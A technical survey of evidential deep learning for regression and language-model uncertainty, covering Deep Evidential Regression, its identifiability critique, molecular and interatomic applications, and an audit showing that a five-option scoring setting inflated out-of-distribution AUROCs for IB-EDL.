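A classifier's evidence count is a sum over classes, but many networks predict a number instead, such as the distance to an object or the solubility of a molecule. For these networks, the evidence count is the number of pseudo-observations behind the prediction. *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely used way to make a network output this count.

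The evidence count is less well justified in regression than in classification, because the standard loss does not determine it even on familiar inputs. In addition, most of the scientific tests measure whether uncertainty tracks error rather than whether it identifies unfamiliar inputs.

### Four outputs instead of one

An ordinary regression network outputs a single number. A network trained by mean-variance estimation outputs two, the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of a normal distribution, and the variance describes the noise in the data. Deep evidential regression treats $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ as unknown and outputs a distribution over both of them, the normal-inverse-gamma distribution:

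$$\mu \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\gamma, \frac{\sigma^2}{\nu}\right), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \Gamma^{-1}(\alpha, \beta)$$

This distribution does the job that the Dirichlet does for class probabilities. The network outputs its four parameters. The prediction is $\gamma$, $\beta$ sets the scale of the noise, and $\nu$ and $\alpha$ behave like counts. In the standard Bayesian calculation, each real observation adds 1 to $\nu$ and ½ to $\alpha$, so $\nu$ is the number of pseudo-observations behind the mean and $2\alpha$ the number behind the variance. The two kinds of uncertainty follow from the parameters:

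$$\text{aleatoric variance} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \text{epistemic variance} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}$$

Suppose a network predicts a distance of 3 metres, with $\nu = 4$, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 2$. The aleatoric variance is 1 and the epistemic variance is 0.25. The average of four real measurements, each with a variance of 1, would also have a variance of 0.25. If $\nu$ fell to 0.1 on an unfamiliar input and the other outputs stayed the same, the epistemic variance would rise to 10.

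The loss has two parts. Averaging over all the values of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ gives a Student's t-distribution for the observed number $y$. This is a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal one. It is centred on $\gamma$, has $2\alpha$ degrees of freedom, and has the squared width

$$w^2 = \frac{\beta(1 + \nu)}{\nu\alpha}$$

The first part of the loss is the negative logarithm of this distribution's density at $y$, so it rewards a good fit. The second part is a regularizer that penalizes evidence in proportion to the error:

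$$\lambda\,|y - \gamma|\,(2\nu + \alpha)$$

If the prediction in the example misses by half a metre, the regularizer is $0.5 \times 11 = 5.5$ before it is multiplied by the weight $\lambda$. It is zero when the prediction is exact, however much evidence the network outputs. Amini and colleagues could not reuse the penalty Sensoy and colleagues designed for classifiers, because the KL divergence from a normal-inverse-gamma distribution with no evidence is undefined.

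They first tried the method on a one-dimensional problem, $y = x^3$ plus noise, with training inputs between −4 and 4. Epistemic uncertainty grew outside that range, as they wanted, but it depended heavily on the weight $\lambda$. As they reduced $\lambda$, uncertainty on unseen inputs decayed to zero. A value of 0.01 worked well for this problem, and they used 0.1 for a larger one.

### From indoor rooms to roads

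The larger problem was estimating depth from a single photograph. Amini and colleagues trained a network on more than 27,000 pairs of colour images and depth maps of indoor scenes. The network output all four parameters for every pixel. For the novelty test, they showed it outdoor driving scenes from the ApolloScape dataset and compared the average predictive entropy of each image with that of indoor images not used in training.

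Entropy was clearly higher on the driving scenes, and the separation was about as good as with dropout or an ensemble. The evidential network needed 0.003 seconds per prediction, compared with 0.010 for an ensemble of five networks and 0.031 for dropout with five passes. Its uncertainty also rose on images altered with the fast gradient sign method, the single-step attack that Sensoy and colleagues had used on classifiers.

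Roads look very different from kitchens, so the driving test uses far OOD inputs. The choice of score matters more. Predictive entropy measures how spread out a prediction is, which depends on $\beta$ as well as on the count. If $\beta$ increases tenfold and the other outputs stay the same, every variance also increases tenfold and the entropy of a normal distribution rises by 1.15 nats, but the number of pseudo-observations doesn't change. The driving test therefore shows that the network became less certain about roads, but not that its evidence fell.

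Amini and colleagues claimed only an empirical result. In their reply to reviewers, they agreed that the method does not guarantee high epistemic uncertainty far from the training data, and relied on their own experiments and similar experiments in classification.

### Two outputs, one constraint

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, raised the more basic objection that the network has four outputs but the t-distribution has only three parameters (a centre, a width and a number of degrees of freedom). For a given $\alpha$, the fit depends on $\beta$ and $\nu$ only through $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$, so the data cannot determine $\beta$ and $\nu$ separately.

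With $\alpha = 2$, for example, a network that outputs $\beta = 1$ and $\nu = 1$ has $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu = 2$. A network that outputs $\beta = 1.8$ and $\nu = 9$ has $1.8 \times 10/9$, which is also 2. Both give the same t-distribution, so they fit any dataset equally well. But the epistemic variance is 1 for the first network and 0.2 for the second. The table shows two more settings with the same fit.

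| $\nu$ | $\beta$ | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Regularizer for an error of 1, before $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.82 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 20 |
| 99 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 200 |

In each row the two variances add up to 2. The data determine only this total, so the split between noise and ignorance is arbitrary. Similarly, some classification losses determine the class probabilities but not the amount of evidence.

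The regularizer breaks the tie in favor of smaller $\nu$, because it decreases with $\nu$ whenever there is any error, and noisy data always leave some error. So the loss keeps falling as $\nu$ shrinks towards zero along this path, however many training examples are near the input. In the limit, the network would classify all of its uncertainty as epistemic.

### What sets the count in practice

Real training stops before it reaches that limit. To see what happens before then, Meinert and colleagues repeated the cubic experiment with 50 networks, each trained for 500 epochs on 1,000 points with a noise standard deviation of 3.

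The regularizer, with weight $\lambda = 0.01$, pushes $\nu$ down in proportion to the current error. Errors are largest at the start, so the first few epochs mostly determine how small $\nu$ becomes. The likelihood term also lowers $\nu$ at first, because a smaller $\nu$ widens the t-distribution, and a wide distribution fits bad predictions better. Once the predictions improve, the distribution is too wide, and the likelihood term counteracts any further fall in $\nu$ until the width matches the noise. After that the errors are small, and $\nu$ falls only slowly.

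The count therefore reflects how quickly the network learned to fit each region. Meinert and colleagues call it a proxy for epistemic uncertainty that "arguably stretches the canonical definition", and they conclude that only relative changes in the count are meaningful.

The network's aleatoric standard deviation was far too low in absolute terms, peaking at roughly 0.7 when the true value was 3 everywhere. The width $w$, however, was about 3. With $\alpha$ near 2, where it settled in these runs, those two figures imply a $\nu$ of about 0.03. Although the network had trained on 1,000 examples, its evidence amounted to about a thirtieth of one pseudo-observation, and some 97% of its predictive variance was classed as epistemic when nearly all of it was noise.

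The evidence count $\nu$ can rank inputs usefully even when its value is wrong, because it is linked to the amount of training data. A region with few training examples contributes fewer updates, so the network tends to fit it later, and $\nu$ ends up lower there.

This link is indirect, however, and applies only where there are some data. Elsewhere, no errors push $\nu$ down, and the outcome again depends on how the network extrapolates. The cubic problem is probably a favourable case. The curve is steepest at the edges of the training range, so an untrained network makes its largest errors there, and $\nu$ may keep falling as the input moves outwards. A function that is hardest to fit in the middle of its range might produce the opposite trend.

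### The depth experiment again

Meinert and colleagues also re-ran the depth experiment with the original scripts, changing only the formula for uncertainty. The published epistemic uncertainty was nearly the same as $w$, the width of the fitted t-distribution, as the table above would suggest for small $\nu$, where epistemic variance makes up almost all of the predictive variance. $1/\sqrt{\nu}$, which depends on the count alone, was less useful for identifying errors and for calibration (whether, for example, 90% of true values fall inside the 90% intervals). Their comparison of indoor and driving scenes does not include $1/\sqrt{\nu}$, so it does not show whether the count itself fell for driving scenes.

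They then trained a network with plain mean-variance estimation, which has no evidence outputs. Its predicted standard deviation also separated indoor scenes from driving scenes, and did so better after 45,000 training steps than after 26,000, though calibration got worse. They suggest that the predicted distribution is much wider than the true noise wherever the model is badly wrong or unsure, so a wide distribution is a decent sign of such problems as long as the true noise is small.

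This makes the driving test considerably weaker evidence for evidential regression. If a network that predicts only a mean and a variance can distinguish roads from kitchens, the evidential network could do so even if its pseudo-observations were meaningless.

### Proposed repairs

Meinert and colleagues suggest using $w$ as the aleatoric uncertainty and $1/\sqrt{\nu}$ as the epistemic uncertainty. The first change corrects the noise estimate in the cubic problem. The second reflects the count more cleanly, but the count is no better determined. In the example with $\alpha = 2$, the two equally good fits give epistemic uncertainties of 1 and 0.33.

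Their second proposal divides the error in the regularizer by $w$, so that an error counts as large only relative to the local noise. They tested a version of this idea on a flat line with a narrow spike in the middle, where the noise was ten times as large on the right as on the left. Under the original loss, epistemic uncertainty around the spike was lopsided, because noise on the right leaked into it. A modified loss removed the asymmetry:

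$$\ln\sigma^2 + (1 + \lambda\nu)\frac{(y-\gamma)^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\beta}{\nu}$$

However, the change increased variation between runs. The ambiguity also remains, since halving both $\beta$ and $\nu$ leaves $\sigma^2$ unchanged and lowers the loss. Meinert and colleagues say they cannot fix the underlying problem. They still consider the original method useful where a high uncertainty value only sends the case to a human, because the exact number then matters less.

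*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) adds a regularization term to fix another fault. When the network assigns very high uncertainty to a training sample, the gradient of the loss shrinks to zero and the network stops learning from that sample, much as evidential classifiers can get stuck at zero evidence. The term restores the gradient. This helps the network learn from its training samples but puts no new constraint on its outputs for inputs it never sees.

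Natural Posterior Network instead computes its evidence count from a density estimate, for both regression and classification, but feature collapse can still make the count too high.

### Error and novelty in molecular prediction

Testing a candidate molecule in the laboratory costs far more than predicting its properties, so chemists want a measure of uncertainty that takes little compute. In *Evidential Deep Learning for Guided Molecular Property Prediction and Discovery*, Soleimany, Amini and colleagues (2021) added the four outputs to networks that take a molecule's structure as input. They checked whether the predictions with the lowest uncertainty also had the lowest error.

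The table gives the rank correlation between uncertainty and error on their larger datasets. A value of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Evidential | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum-mechanical properties (QM9) | 0.469 | 0.244 |
| Docking scores for 50,240 molecules | 0.163 | 0.040 |
| Network using three-dimensional structures | 0.361 | 0.220 |

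The evidential networks did better in all three cases, though 0.163 is a weak correlation. In the last row, the ensemble's predictions were more accurate overall, with a mean error of 0.0204 against 0.0298 for the evidential network. Among the 5% of predictions that each method rated most certain, the evidential network had the lower error, 0.0112 against 0.0129. Results were mixed on four smaller datasets. The evidential method had a higher rank correlation than both the ensemble and dropout on two of them, but dropout was better at selecting accurate predictions on lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat).

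This is the right test for a chemist who wants to discard unreliable predictions, but it doesn't measure whether the network recognises that a molecule is unfamiliar. A network can predict a new kind of molecule accurately, and it can be badly wrong about a familiar kind because the measurements were noisy.

Epistemic variance depends on both noise and the evidence count $\nu$, since it equals the aleatoric variance divided by $\nu$. Suppose half of the molecules in a test set come from a noisy assay, and the network learns to output a $\beta$ of 18 for them and 1.8 for the rest, with $\alpha = 2$ and $\nu = 9$ throughout. Their epistemic variances are then 2 and 0.2. Ranking the molecules by epistemic variance will track error well, although the evidence count is the same for every molecule and could not detect an unfamiliar one.

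### Interatomic potentials

Simulations of atoms offer a cleaner setting because the training data come from quantum-mechanical calculations and contain almost no noise. The network predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom, and the simulation uses those forces to move the atoms step by step. If the atoms reach an arrangement unlike the training data, the predicted forces can be wrong enough to ruin the simulation.

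Tan, Urata and colleagues (2023), in *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials*, compared four methods on this task: an ensemble, mean-variance estimation, evidential regression, and a mixture of normal distributions fitted to the features of a trained network. Out-of-distribution detectors for images also use density estimates like the last of these. The paper's AUROC figures also concern error, since they measure how well uncertainty picks out high-error structures. But the three datasets differ in how far the test structures lie from the training data, so the comparison is informative about novelty as well.

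The first dataset, rMD17, contains snapshots of ten small molecules, and the test snapshots come from the same simulations as the training ones. Evidential regression did best here on every measure except calibration. The density estimate did worst, though its results were within the error bars of the others.

For the second dataset, ammonia, the networks were trained on 78 arrangements with energies of up to 5 kcal/mol and tested on 200 with energies of up to 100 kcal/mol. The ensemble and the density estimate ranked errors best, evidential regression ranked them fairly well, and mean-variance estimation did worst. The density estimate's improvement from last place on the first dataset makes sense if it measures distance from the training data, because that distance predicts error much better when some test inputs are far from the training data than when all are familiar.

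Tan and colleagues also ran simulations with each network. When the networks were trained on the initial data, 50% of the ammonia simulations stayed stable with the ensemble, 42% with evidential regression, 33% with the density method's network and 25% with mean-variance estimation. The simulations did not use the uncertainty estimates, so these figures reflect how accurate the forces were.

Each method then searched for the arrangements it was most uncertain about and added them to its training data. After two rounds and 40 new arrangements, the stable share rose by 52 percentage points for the density method and by roughly 30 to 40 for the other three. Only the ensemble then correctly predicted the energy barrier for ammonia's best-known motion, in which the molecule turns inside out like an umbrella.

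On the third dataset, silica glass, evidential regression did worst. Its search found structures with lower energies than any in the training data, while the ensemble's search found structures with large forces. Adding the ensemble's structures made simulations much more stable in the next round, but adding the evidential model's structures brought no improvement. So a good ranking on a fixed test set does not ensure that high uncertainty identifies useful new data.

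Two observations by Tan and colleagues fit the objection by Meinert and colleagues. Evidential uncertainties on rMD17 spanned eight orders of magnitude, and training was often numerically unstable because the loss drove $\nu$, $\beta$ and $\alpha - 1$ towards zero. Tan and colleagues concluded that evidential regression was not the best choice in any of the three cases. The ensemble had an advantage, but its five networks took about five times as much training time and memory as one.

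### Correcting predictions with similar molecules

A more recent method uses the epistemic variance to improve predictions instead of flagging inputs. Gruich, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction*, correct each prediction with the measured values of similar training molecules, and give those values more weight when the epistemic variance is high. The full method reduced the root mean squared error on 14 of 16 datasets, by a median of 19.4%, and by 38.9% on one of them, BACE. These gains do not show that the variance is higher for unfamiliar molecules.

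Most of that gain came from choosing better neighbours. A simpler version, which used the same evidential network and combined values in the same way but chose neighbours by structural similarity alone, reduced the error on BACE by only 6.9%. Both versions also compare chemical fingerprints (lists of the small substructures in a molecule) and give less weight to neighbours whose fingerprints differ more. Information about how close a molecule is to the training data therefore comes from comparing it directly with those data, and a chemist could use that comparison as a novelty score without any evidential network.

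## Language models and the number of answer options

It is hard to compare a question with everything in a large language model's training data, as a chemist can do with a new molecule and a training set, because the model has learned from a large share of all public text. An evidence count that fell on unfamiliar questions would therefore be useful, and several groups have trained language models to output evidence counts, mostly for multiple-choice questions. One group reported AUROCs of up to 0.95 for separating familiar from unfamiliar questions, but most of that separation came from a setting in the scoring code that gave the unfamiliar questions a fifth answer option.

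### From option letters to evidence

A language model outputs one logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. It answers a multiple-choice question by predicting the next token, which should be the letter of the correct option. To make the model evidential, researchers keep only the logits for the option letters and convert each one to evidence with softplus. They then compute $S$ and vacuity as in any evidential classifier. If the logits for A to D are 6, 1, 0 and −2, the evidence is 6.00, 1.31, 0.69 and 0.13, so $S = 12.1$ and vacuity is 0.33.

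The researchers then fine-tune the model with an evidential loss, continuing its training on a small set of questions with known answers. They usually use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones.

In *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning*, Li, Rügamer and colleagues (2025) used this approach to reduce the overconfidence that ordinary fine-tuning causes. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions. Ordinary fine-tuning left an average gap of 10.5 percentage points between the model's confidence and its accuracy. The original evidential loss reduced this calibration error to 8.3 points, and their method, information-bottleneck EDL (IB-EDL), reduced it to 2.3.

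IB-EDL addresses a known weakness of the original loss, which puts no limit on evidence for the correct answer. For each option, the model outputs the mean $\mu_k$ and spread $\sigma_k$ of a normal distribution, and the method draws several logits from it, for example 20. The loss is the usual squared error, averaged over the draws, plus a penalty:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_k\left(\mu_k^2 + \sigma_k^2 - 2\ln\sigma_k\right)$$

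The penalty is lowest when every mean is 0 and every spread is 1. The logits are then noise that carries no information about the question, so moving away from this state lowers the total loss only if it improves the answers enough to outweigh the penalty. A mean of 4 adds $8\beta$ to the loss and a mean of 40 adds $800\beta$, so the penalty mainly discourages very large evidence. All the draws share one pass through the language model, which keeps the extra computation below 2%.

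A logit of 0 still gives 0.69 units of evidence after softplus, so four such logits give a vacuity of 0.59. The penalty therefore pulls the evidence count towards a moderate value from both above and below. Like the other losses that use no outliers, it applies only to training questions.

The designer again has to choose a weight, $\beta$, and calibration can depend heavily on it. *Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (2026) reports that, on one set of science questions, raising $\beta$ from 0.00015 to 0.0005 increased one model's calibration error from 0.047 to 0.121 but reduced a smaller model's error from 0.099 to 0.054.

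For the detection test, Li and colleagues treated OpenBookQA questions as familiar. They took the unfamiliar questions from ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy, two other sets of science questions, and from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. The table gives their published AUROCs for Llama3-8B.

| Method and score | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, maximum probability | 0.631 | 0.581 | 0.644 |
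| Original evidential loss, vacuity | 0.790 | 0.748 | 0.776 |
| IB-EDL, maximum probability | 0.889 | 0.881 | 0.892 |
| IB-EDL, vacuity | 0.926 | 0.948 | 0.855 |

### The fifth option

McNamara came close to these results with the original code but not with an independent implementation. The results differed because the original code scored the familiar questions with four answer options and all the unfamiliar ones with five. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, but nearly all ARC questions have four.

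Vacuity is $K/S$, so a question with $S = 20$ has a vacuity of 0.20 when $K$ is 4 and 0.25 when $K$ is 5, even though the question and the model's output are the same. Only the unfamiliar questions got this increase, so they appeared more novel than they were.

McNamara proves two propositions about such changes. The first covers the harmless case, in which every question, familiar or not, gets $m$ extra options with no evidence. A vacuity of $u$ then becomes

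$$u' = \frac{u\,(K+m)}{K+m\,u}$$

With four real options and one extra, a score of 0.20 becomes 0.24 and a score of 0.50 becomes 0.56. A higher old score always gives a higher new score, so the ranking of the questions stays the same, and so do AUROC and AUPR.

The second proposition covers a change to the unfamiliar questions alone. If $S$ stays fixed and $K$ goes from 4 to 5, their vacuities all grow by a factor of 1.25, while those of the familiar questions stay the same. This error distorts AUROC most when the evidence count barely varies, because the two groups then overlap least after the change. Suppose both groups have vacuities spread evenly from 0.18 to 0.22, so AUROC is 0.5. The change moves the unfamiliar group to between 0.225 and 0.275, above every familiar question, and raises AUROC to 1. If both groups were instead spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, the same error would raise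 AUROC only to 0.62.

To isolate the effect of the number of options, McNamara re-scored one fixed set of predictions for ARC-Challenge. AUROC was 0.581 when every question had four options, 0.851 with one empty option added to the unfamiliar questions, and 0.926 with four added. It stayed at 0.581 when the familiar and unfamiliar questions received the same number of empty options.

The original code instead used the model's real output for the letter E as the fifth class, which adds to $S$ as well as to $K$. Vacuity still rises as long as E's Dirichlet parameter is below the average of the other options, which means less than 4 units of evidence for E when $S = 20$ without it. The larger $S$ also lowers the maximum probability, so the error inflated that score too.

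The next table gives McNamara's results from running the original code with both settings. The scores are AUROC by vacuity for Llama3-8B trained on OpenBookQA.

| Unfamiliar questions | Original loss, five options | Original loss, four options | IB-EDL, five options | IB-EDL, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.866 | 0.601 | 0.967 | 0.670 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.855 | 0.546 | 0.961 | 0.596 |
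| CommonsenseQA | 0.873 | 0.650 | 0.941 | 0.597 |
| MMLU mathematics | 0.951 | 0.918 | 0.979 | 0.865 |

On ARC-Easy, both models perform close to guessing once the number of options matches. AUPR for IB-EDL fell even further, from 0.943 to 0.238, where guessing would score 0.174. The ARC rows give the clearest comparison because the questions are the same under both settings. For CommonsenseQA, McNamara had to remove the questions whose correct answer was E, so part of the drop on that dataset may come from the change in the test set.

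The mathematics questions come from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Li and colleagues had correctly scored them with four options, and McNamara added the five-option version only as a check. With four options, the original loss still reached 0.918, so the evidence count did fall on a subject far from the training questions. Using five options hid the contrast between mathematics and the science questions in ARC-Easy. In McNamara's own implementation, IB-EDL with five options scored 0.972 on ARC-Easy and 0.939 on mathematics, which would suggest that science was further from the training questions. With four options, the scores were 0.545 and 0.723.

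In the corrected results, IB-EDL was a worse detector than the original loss on mathematics in both implementations when vacuity was the score. Its maximum probability worked better than its vacuity (0.914 against 0.865 in the original code, 0.870 against 0.723 in McNamara's). A plausible reason is that the bottleneck penalty squeezes the evidence into a narrow range, which would also explain why, on every dataset, the extra option inflated IB-EDL's scores more than it inflated those of the original loss.

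McNamara repeated the experiment with a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B. With the correct setting, vacuity gave an AUROC on ARC-Easy of 0.376 for the original loss and 0.406 for IB-EDL, both worse than guessing. The model usually produced more evidence for these questions than for the ones it was trained on. ARC-Easy may be easier than OpenBookQA, in which case the evidence count was following difficulty, as it often does in image classifiers.

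### Origin and limits of the finding

McNamara traced the five-option setting to the code of Laplace-LoRA, an earlier method for estimating uncertainty in fine-tuned language models. It passed from there to IB-EDL and to C-LoRA, a 2025 method. Of the 7,787 ARC questions, 7,750 have four options, 22 have three and 15 have five. Whoever chose five may have wanted to cover the 15 questions with five options, and the choice would matter little for measuring accuracy.

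The audit's claim is only about comparing vacuity across different numbers of classes. McNamara does not dispute that IB-EDL improves calibration, and in the audit's own runs the method's calibration error was about 0.03, compared with 0.04 for the original loss. MCML (2025), a description of the method by the institute where its inventors work, was published before the audit and so does not address it.

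McNamara also argues that the setting does not distort comparisons within each paper, since it applied to every method. This is uncertain, because a fifth class may change some scores more than others.

The published AUROC for ordinary fine-tuning on ARC-Easy was 0.581, and the corrected figure for IB-EDL is 0.596, so IB-EDL's large advantage in the published table may have come mostly from the number of answer options used in scoring. Testing this would require re-scoring the ordinary model with four options too.

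Each corrected figure comes from a single training run. The drop caused by the setting is exact for a given set of predictions, but the level of the figure is not, as the gap between 0.865 and 0.723 for IB-EDL on mathematics shows. The audit covers two evidential methods and only multiple-choice questions.

### What is unfamiliar to a language model?

An image network's classes have fixed meanings, but the letter A in multiple-choice questions stands for a different answer each time. A question on any subject fits the format if one of its options is correct.

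McNamara therefore distinguishes between a new dataset, a new domain and a new task format. ARC is a new dataset for a model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, but both contain science questions, and the pretraining data probably included plenty of similar text and may have included the test questions. If the model can answer ARC's questions, a fall in evidence would be a false alarm, and an AUROC near 0.5 is not obviously a failure.

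The evidence count fell on mathematics questions, which come from a new domain. But these questions are probably also harder for the models, so the fall may be due to difficulty, novelty or both. In *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) found that Dirichlet strength differs even between familiar classes, especially in language models, and they attribute this pattern to the classes that a model tends to misclassify. Comparing only questions that the model answers correctly would be a fairer test of novelty.

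A model fine-tuned on questions with four options might reasonably be less certain when the format changes to five. But vacuity, $K/S$, rises whether or not the model is less certain, so the rise cannot be used as evidence that it is.

### Converting a finished model

Fine-tuning with an evidential loss can make a model less accurate. Chun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Transformation Network*, leave the model as it is and train a small extra network that rescales its logits. The network reads the model's last internal representation of the question and outputs a distribution over a positive number $A$. The Dirichlet parameters are then

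$$\alpha_k = \mathrm{softplus}(A\,z_k) + b_k$$

where the $b_k$ are learned constants that replace the usual 1. Suppose the logits are 6, 1, 0 and 0 and each $b_k$ is 1. With $A = 1$ the vacuity is 0.31, and with $A = 5$ it is 0.10. Multiplying all the logits by one positive number keeps their order, which protects the model's accuracy. The method averages the predictions over several draws of $A$, and about ten are enough.

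They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B with two familiar datasets, OpenBookQA and the reading-comprehension set RACE. The unfamiliar questions came from MMLU and covered mathematics, computer science and health. They restricted the output to the letters A to D throughout, which avoids the problem of the fifth option. The table gives AUPR with familiar questions as the positive class.

| Method and score | RACE | OpenBookQA |
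|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, maximum probability | 96.0% | 89.8% |
| Original evidential loss, mutual information | 87.7% | 70.2% |
| IB-EDL, mutual information | 86.0% | 68.2% |
| Converted model, mutual information | 94.5% | 89.8% |
| Converted model, differential entropy | 94.7% | 90.9% |
| Converted model, maximum probability | 96.8% | 91.7% |

Conversion clearly beat evidential fine-tuning, but Chun and colleagues applied the rival methods to small validation sets. This reduced IB-EDL's accuracy on OpenBookQA to 81.6%, compared with 87.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison with the first row is more important. The converted model's best score was its maximum probability, which uses only the predicted probabilities. Its mutual information, which depends more on the evidence count, was no better than the ordinary model's maximum probability. *Evidential Transformation Network*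 acknowledges in its supplement that the benefits are largely empirical, and that the success of such simple scaling may reflect weaknesses in evidential training.

Ordinary training leaves the Dirichlet strength undetermined, as Chun and colleagues also prove, so treating the raw token logits as evidence is not a reliable substitute for the extra network. Adding 10 to each logit in the example above would reduce the vacuity from 0.31 to 0.08 (with $A = 1$) without changing the softmax probabilities. Using the logits this way also requires choosing how many tokens to count as classes, so the score again depends on $K$.

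### Distilling a group of prompts

In *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025) train an evidential model to reproduce the disagreement between several predictions, much as Bootstrap Distillation does for images. In their main detection test, the predictions come from a single language model, Mistral 7B, which classifies each text under several differently worded prompts. The evidential model needs only one pass per text instead of one per prompt, and it ran 11 to 36 times faster.

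The detection test used models trained on Amazon reviews with two classes, positive and negative. The unfamiliar texts were film reviews (SST2), YouTube comments and questions from Yahoo Answers. The table gives AUROC, with mutual information as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. The softmax student learned only the teacher's average prediction.

| Unfamiliar texts | Teacher, epistemic | Evidential student, epistemic | Evidential student, aleatoric | Softmax student, entropy |
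|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| YouTube comments | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Yahoo questions | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

McNamara points out that the last row has the same flaw as the ARC results. The Yahoo task has ten classes and the Amazon task has two, so entropy can reach 2.30 nats on Yahoo but only 0.69 on Amazon. The student's average on the Yahoo questions was 2.16. A perfect AUROC for total or aleatoric uncertainty is therefore weak evidence that the questions were unfamiliar to the student.

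The film reviews are more interesting because both tasks have two classes. The student separated the two kinds of review much better than its teacher, which could not tell them apart, so it cannot have learned this from the teacher's disagreement. Nemani and colleagues suggest that the separation is a side effect of stopping training early or of the Dirichlet output. Aleatoric uncertainty separated the texts at least as well as epistemic uncertainty in every row, which makes it doubtful that the student's evidence count was what helped.

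### Free-form text

All these methods need a fixed list of classes, which written answers don't have. In *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues instead use the meanings of several sampled answers. They object that existing methods of this type, which estimate entropy from the meanings that appear in a small sample, ignore meanings the model could have produced but did not. Their method is meant to detect factually wrong answers rather than unfamiliar questions, and because it needs several samples, it takes more computation than evidential models that need only a single pass.

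*EvidentialRAG* (2026) applies the Dirichlet distribution to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers using documents found by a search. It converts the retrieved passages into evidence, so high vacuity means that the passages give little support to any answer. Because the evidence count describes the documents, it can be high even for a question unlike anything in the model's training data, as long as the search finds good sources.
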